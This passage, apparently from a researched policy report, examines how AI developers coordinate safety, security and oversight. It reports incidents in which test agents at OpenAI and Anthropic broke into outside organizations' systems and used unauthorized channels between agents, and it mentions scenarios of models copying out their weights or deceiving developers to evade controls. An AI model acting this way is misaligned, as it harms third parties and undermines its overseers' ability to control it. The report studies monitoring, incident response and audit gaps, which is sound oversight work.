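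| Remedy | Model it most resembles | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed severity levels, with unauthorized contact between agents as a reason to escalate | Shared review with a fixed trigger | Late May |
| Joint alerts to safety, security and research staff | Shared review at short notice | 27 June |
| Named rights to stop and restart work | Accountable officer, if one person holds them | 27 June and 7 July |
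| Pause unless responders can rule out a real problem | None; the rule can work with all three models | 19 July |

None of these remedies is a merger. OpenAI is centralizing a procedure, while the teams that follow it keep their own managers.

The effect of the time limits is easiest to estimate for 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. With 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision, they would have paused the tests by 13:03. But the July alert came from a cybersecurity tool, and the 30-minute target applies to the system that monitors models' written reasoning, so OpenAI would need to apply the same limits to both kinds of alert.

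The pause rule might have changed nothing on 27 June, because the responders had explained the alert as coming from a test. Under the new rule, staff can still let the activity continue if they treat "it's only a test" as proof of a false alarm. OpenAI could close this loophole by counting an alarm as false only when the activity didn't happen or stayed within the task's limits.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which is enough time to stop a test. If the monitoring had been running in May, it might also have caught the earlier activity. But better detectors alone won't make people act on warnings, and employees already had warnings that the company didn't use. The internal team had seen the message board more than six weeks before the break-in began on 11 July, and the responders had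 found it on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

Naming decision-makers therefore matters at least as much as the alerts, and OpenAI was still planning this when it published the report. Requiring certain teams to join a call is not enough if nobody on the call can refuse a restart. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page, which would cover nights and weekends but not cases where a responder answers and misjudges the situation.

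OpenAI had difficulty stopping everything even after deciding to do so. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The responders apparently lacked a complete record of what they were responsible for, much like the Energy Department's merged office, whose list of nuclear facilities was outdated. OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload. Any of the three organizational models would need such a tool.

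### Two companies, one test environment

OpenAI ran its own test environment, so the early signals reached its own employees. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic wrote the instructions telling the models they had no internet access, but Irregular ran the environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged in July that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or read the test records more thoroughly.

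Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July, it had looked through 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents. It informed the three affected organizations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. It also informed Irregular, which ran the environment, on 27 July, four days after halting the tests. That delay could have mattered if another developer had been using the same set-up.

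The first search overlooked a set of runs that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the runs in August while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator, so the incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic doesn't say which team ordered the halt or led the search, so its account is weaker evidence about gaps between its teams. It deserves credit for deciding quickly on 23 July, but it had OpenAI's example to go by. OpenAI's staff had to recognize a kind of incident that no company had yet described.

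A large effort to bring staff together had not prevented the incidents. In April, Anthropic's security team had begun a company-wide programme to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for a while to work on safeguards and security. Yet Anthropic admitted in August that this work had missed evaluations, especially outside ones. The company usually reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests had ended. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had similarly focused on employees' coding work and did not cover the tests that went wrong. Both companies therefore left gaps in their monitoring of tests run with reduced safeguards.

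More contact between teams would have helped only if someone had put the test environment on the agenda. A developer could start by listing every place where its models run, including those that belong to other companies, and deciding who is responsible for each.

Anthropic responded to the problem of ownership by approaching the fixes as though it were solely responsible. It also asks partners to verify before every test that the environment is closed, and to monitor the tests as they run. Car makers and their suppliers divide such tasks in a written agreement so that each task has one owner. Having both companies check takes more work, but it protects against the mistake that happened here, as long as each company does its own check and doesn't accept the other's assurance.

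Another change made the companies less dependent on each other. Anthropic now wants models to be instructed not to use the internet, rather than told that they have no access to it. If the network is misconfigured, the claim about access is false, and the model then has to work out what else might be untrue. An instruction not to use the internet still applies however the partner has set up the network.

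### The October dismissals

Outside investigators need information that a company would normally keep secret, so someone has to decide what employees may tell them. That question is part of a dispute between OpenAI and three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom it dismissed around the start of October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October and said the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

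On 9 October, OpenAI said it had parted ways with the three researchers after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company's denial that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI called the conduct a breach of trust and argued that its work requires a high degree of trust. It did not publicly specify what each researcher had done. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also sent an internal memo.

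The researchers had published their account a day earlier, in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny stepping outside the mandates of their jobs in their dealings with outsiders, and each case is different:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter describes internal policies as "being developed in real time" and maintains that he tried to follow them as they stood.
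- Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. By the letter's account, he consulted his managers, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

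The three also deny leaking information about new model designs to a news site, and object that nobody asked them about a rumour involving a memo to the board. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without further details. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

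The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear, and both could be partly right. A company can have a clear rule against giving confidential documents to outsiders but no settled rule about what its contact person may discuss with an investigator. The researchers' work required them to talk to outsiders. OpenAI has good reason to protect its secrets, and it may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing more of them or exposing the people involved. But each side is defending its own conduct, and neither has published the policies or messages in question. The public evidence doesn't establish whether any of the three broke a rule, or whether their views on safety played a part.

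Korbak and Balesni both held something like an interface role, but theirs was between the company and people outside it. Whichever account is correct, written duties and limits like those in the aviation rules would help, because they make a breach easier to prove and protect an employee who stays within them. Anthropic's agreement with METR on Anthropic's four incidents includes one such provision, which allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

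A fuller set of rules could fit on a page. For example, an investigator might ask the contact person for records of a failed test and a description of the unreleased model that took it. The rules would let the contact send the records at once because they fall within the agreed investigation. A named executive would have to approve the description and would have four hours to answer. A log would show what the contact sent and who agreed to it. Wang's case, as the letter describes it, needs a simpler measure. Access to another person's email could expire after a fixed period, so that nobody has to remember to remove it.

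In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking, but employees who can't tell where the limits are may keep quiet anyway. A cautious employee might not mention something like the observation in late May, when an agent had done something odd and nobody yet knew whether it was important.

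## What do laws, commitments and auditors require?

None of the main public rules for AI developers requires a company to merge its alignment, misuse and weight-security teams, or to keep them apart. Those rules are the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, two state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026.

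| Instrument | Who reports to whom | How safety and security teams relate | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Names four responsibilities and gives one way of allocating them that counts as compliance | Left open, but one report must cover the work of both | Voluntary means of complying with a binding law |
| SB 53 | Left open, but the company must publish its practices | Left open | Binding |
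| RAISE Act | Left open, much as in California | Left open | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Prescribes four layers, from the staff who run controls up to a board committee | Left open | Voluntary |

Rules in older industries are more specific. The automotive safety standard specifies a safety manager role, the US nuclear rule requires operators to check safety and security changes against each other, and European aviation law requires companies to appoint someone responsible for information security.

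### Owners and monitors under the EU Code

The Code distinguishes four responsibilities. Owners manage the risks from a model and lead the response to serious incidents. Other people support and monitor the owners, including by carrying out risk assessments. Someone must give the board assurance, which is evidence about whether the whole process is adequate. The board or a similar independent body oversees all of this. Developers can allocate these responsibilities to suit their own structure, but the text on the Future of Life Institute's site describes one allocation under which they are presumed to comply.

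In that allocation, the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or product, own it. At least one other executive, for example a chief risk officer, monitors the risk and "must not also be responsible for" research, product development or similar core business. A head of internal audit or someone comparable provides assurance, and a board committee has oversight. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

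The people who build the models therefore can't treat risk as another department's problem, and the executive who checks on them isn't responsible for launching products. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety, would qualify as an owner but not as a monitor. OpenAI would need someone else as monitor unless it could show that a different allocation works as well. Google's transfer of its risk testers to global affairs fits the condition more easily, because that division builds no models. Like the car makers' grades, the condition doesn't account for any interest in pleasing officials.

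The Code covers safety and security in separate commitments. Its examples of safety measures include filters, training a model to refuse requests, and limiting access to vetted users, so most alignment and misuse work falls under the safety commitment. The security commitment covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A company could assign the two commitments to departments that rarely communicate.

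Those departments have to combine their work in the Model Report, which the developer sends to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The developer must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable, both individually and together, and must leave a margin in case someone bypasses or disables a safeguard. A misuse team can't write that justification alone, because its filters do nothing about a stolen copy of the model.

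The requirement to judge risks together partly addresses a criticism in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) that developers' policies are divided by type of hazard and have no triggers for cases that involve more than one type. In one of the paper's examples, a model copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself. Security staff might record a theft and alignment staff a failed attempt at self-improvement, with neither event reaching the threshold for a strong response. The Code gives developers a reason to look at such combinations, although a developer could also produce the overall judgement by merely compiling the separate ones.

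Meeting the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents also depends on the links between teams. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights, within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. If an alignment researcher recognises such a breach on Monday and the people who write the reports hear about it on Thursday, they may have only two days left, because the researcher's knowledge may count as the company's.

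Developers must describe in their safety framework how they allocate responsibility, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. An official can then ask why one person is listed as both owner and monitor. But the description may be vague. METR's framework template (2025) has headings for resources, risk culture and incident readiness, and a company could fill in all of them without naming anybody. The Code does at least count access to information among the resources responsible staff need, along with people, money and computing power.

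The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights, responds to serious incidents and uses "internal governance practices" to make sure all this happens. The law doesn't specify those practices, so a developer could describe a merged team, a set of shared reviews or a single responsible officer.

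Once the developer has published its choice, however, it must comply, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. These rules give a cautious legal department some reason to be vague. A company that writes "the head of security approves every test without filters" would have to publicly justify dropping that approval, while one that writes "senior leaders review significant risks" could reorganize without changing the text.

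SB 53's list of critical safety incidents covers all three teams' work. It includes theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if either leads to injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency office. No single team would see every kind of incident, so somebody has to collect reports from all three.

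The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This lets a specialist in a merged team report serious dangers and breaches of the law without going through their manager. SB 53 protects employees who report to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so it might not help someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR.

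New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws let companies decide how to organize their teams. The most important difference for coordination is that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic took weeks to settle whether its models' break-ins were operational or alignment failures. Under New York's deadline, a company would need to report such an incident before settling that question.

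### The White House Accord

The accord comes closer than either state law to prescribing a structure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. The first consists of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep models from breaking into systems. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. In the fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team, and the outside auditor or evaluator.

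The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They set no dates in September, but agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
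| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

The auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against, which is a little awkward, and Stan notes that they have no fixed date to finish. An early start could still be useful if the companies let auditors comment on the standards. But auditors who help write a standard will find it harder to report later that it is poor.

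All six companies could meet the first deadline without changing much. A developer that already has an alignment team could call it the internal team. That team would then be checking controls it had built, although the accord treats running the controls and checking them as separate layers. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to monitor alignment in critical areas so that models don't access systems unexpectedly. That wording describes the summer's incidents fairly well, but it doesn't obviously include people stealing the weights, so a company could satisfy it and leave its weight-security staff out of the team.

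The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) also emphasises these terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Embarrassment is the most likely consequence for a developer that misses a date.

### Internal audit and its options

Both the Code and the accord depend on someone reviewing the work of those who do the checking. In banks and listed companies, internal audit does this by examining whether other departments' controls work and reporting to the board. Its head, often called the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan for the board to approve. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices for a developer that wants such a function. The paper draws on professional standards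 and other industries, and doesn't test an audit function at an AI company.

The first choice is what to audit. The paper separates three levels, each with its own blind spot.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and filters reliable | Whether someone could steal the weights |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | How often users get past a model's refusals |
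| Governance | Who decides on releases and whether warnings reach the board | Whether the technical protections work |

Model audits give the most direct evidence, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid for longer, but they can be badly misleading. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures in 2017, yet attackers got in through a known weakness that nobody had patched. Many hand-offs between the alignment, misuse and weight-security teams cross these levels, which is a good reason to audit all three levels. An auditor who looks only at the sandbox, for example, can't tell how strong it needs to be, because that depends on the model.

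A company also has to decide who does the audits. Its own employees know its systems and can work within its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt that it can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to the company's secrets and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with an internal head of audit who brings in specialists and decides what each may see. A company can also change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and then brought most of it in-house by 2024. Developers that recruit auditors from their own safety teams need a waiting period before those people audit controls they helped design.

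Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. The paper puts the interval between major AI model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit would happen only about once every three releases. Quarterly audits would keep up better but take a lot of specialists' time, and the paper reserves them for the riskiest areas or the period after an incident. Automated checks can run continuously if the company invests in them.

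Auditors can respond to unexpected events with a rapid review, which gives limited assurance in six to eight weeks. This is fast for an audit but slow compared with the pace at which AI developers work. If OpenAI had ordered one on the day in late May when a team saw agents using an improvised message board, the result would have arrived between about 7 and 21 July. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July and connected them with the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July.

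### What an audit finds between two teams

The last choice is about information, which the paper divides into four kinds. The hypothetical four-week test shows how much each kind would reveal about the evaluator's unchecked internet connection.

Structural information, such as organization charts, would show only that the developer has three teams with three managers. Procedural information would be more useful, because the auditor could compare the teams' written plans and see that each assumes the environment is closed. Operational information includes incident records and interviews, in which each team would give a different answer about who checked the connection. Technical information, such as network logs, would show that the connection is open.

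The material most useful to an auditor is also the most dangerous to share, so developers can limit access to a fixed period, or have the auditor read sensitive files in a closed environment and take nothing away. An auditor who saw only the organization charts would probably approve of this developer, because it has a specialist team for each area.

The auditor can report to the board that nobody is responsible for the check, but a manager has to assign it. If two managers each think it is the other's job, the board or chief executive has to choose. An auditor who took over the check would soon be auditing their own work. The auditor can instead return in three months to see whether whoever was assigned the check is doing it. Managers can also reject the finding. When federal auditors reported in 2008 that the Energy Department's merged office was too far from the nuclear sites, the department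 declined to station the office's staff at the sites.

An audit also comes too late for many hand-offs. An auditor can find that nobody called the evaluator during last month's test, whereas a liaison would have made the call. If a developer responds to coordination problems by adding auditors, it will document its gaps better without much reducing their number.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

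In late 2026 two developers gave outsiders longer access. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. For comparison, the EU Code bars developers from delaying the findings of certain outside evaluators by more than 30 business days in all but exceptional cases.

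METR has access similar to a bank examiner's, but it lacks a regulator's powers. It can publish what it finds, and a company that dislikes the result can end the arrangement when the agreement allows. Publication is a real sanction for a company that depends on its reputation for safety, though a weaker one than losing a licence.

The six METR staff at Anthropic are better placed to see across alignment, misuse and security. In principle, they could read an alignment report and then ask a security engineer about the sandbox. Whether they do depends on their priorities. METR's published work on Anthropic has concentrated on what models might do by themselves, including sabotage and automated research. Staff with that focus could easily overlook the contractor platforms that ran without biological-weapons filters.

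At OpenAI, external assessors have separate scopes. Apollo is best known for studying deception by models, METR for measuring what models can do, and Transluce and Goodfire for examining how models work internally. None of the four specialises in protecting model weights from theft. If each assessor stays within its specialism, the external assessments will have gaps in much the same places as the internal ones.

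The accord allows the outside checker to be an "auditor or evaluator", so a developer might name one of these organizations to meet the 31 December deadline, though the work is different. Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance at AI developers mostly covered narrow technical questions, with little evidence that it covered governance or a developer's compliance with its own framework. Measuring a model's hacking ability doesn't establish whether the right people would hear about the result. A developer could ask one assessor to examine a hand-off between disciplines instead of a single discipline. For example, the assessor could examine every step that has to go right between an alignment researcher's warning about a model and a security engineer's change to its sandbox.
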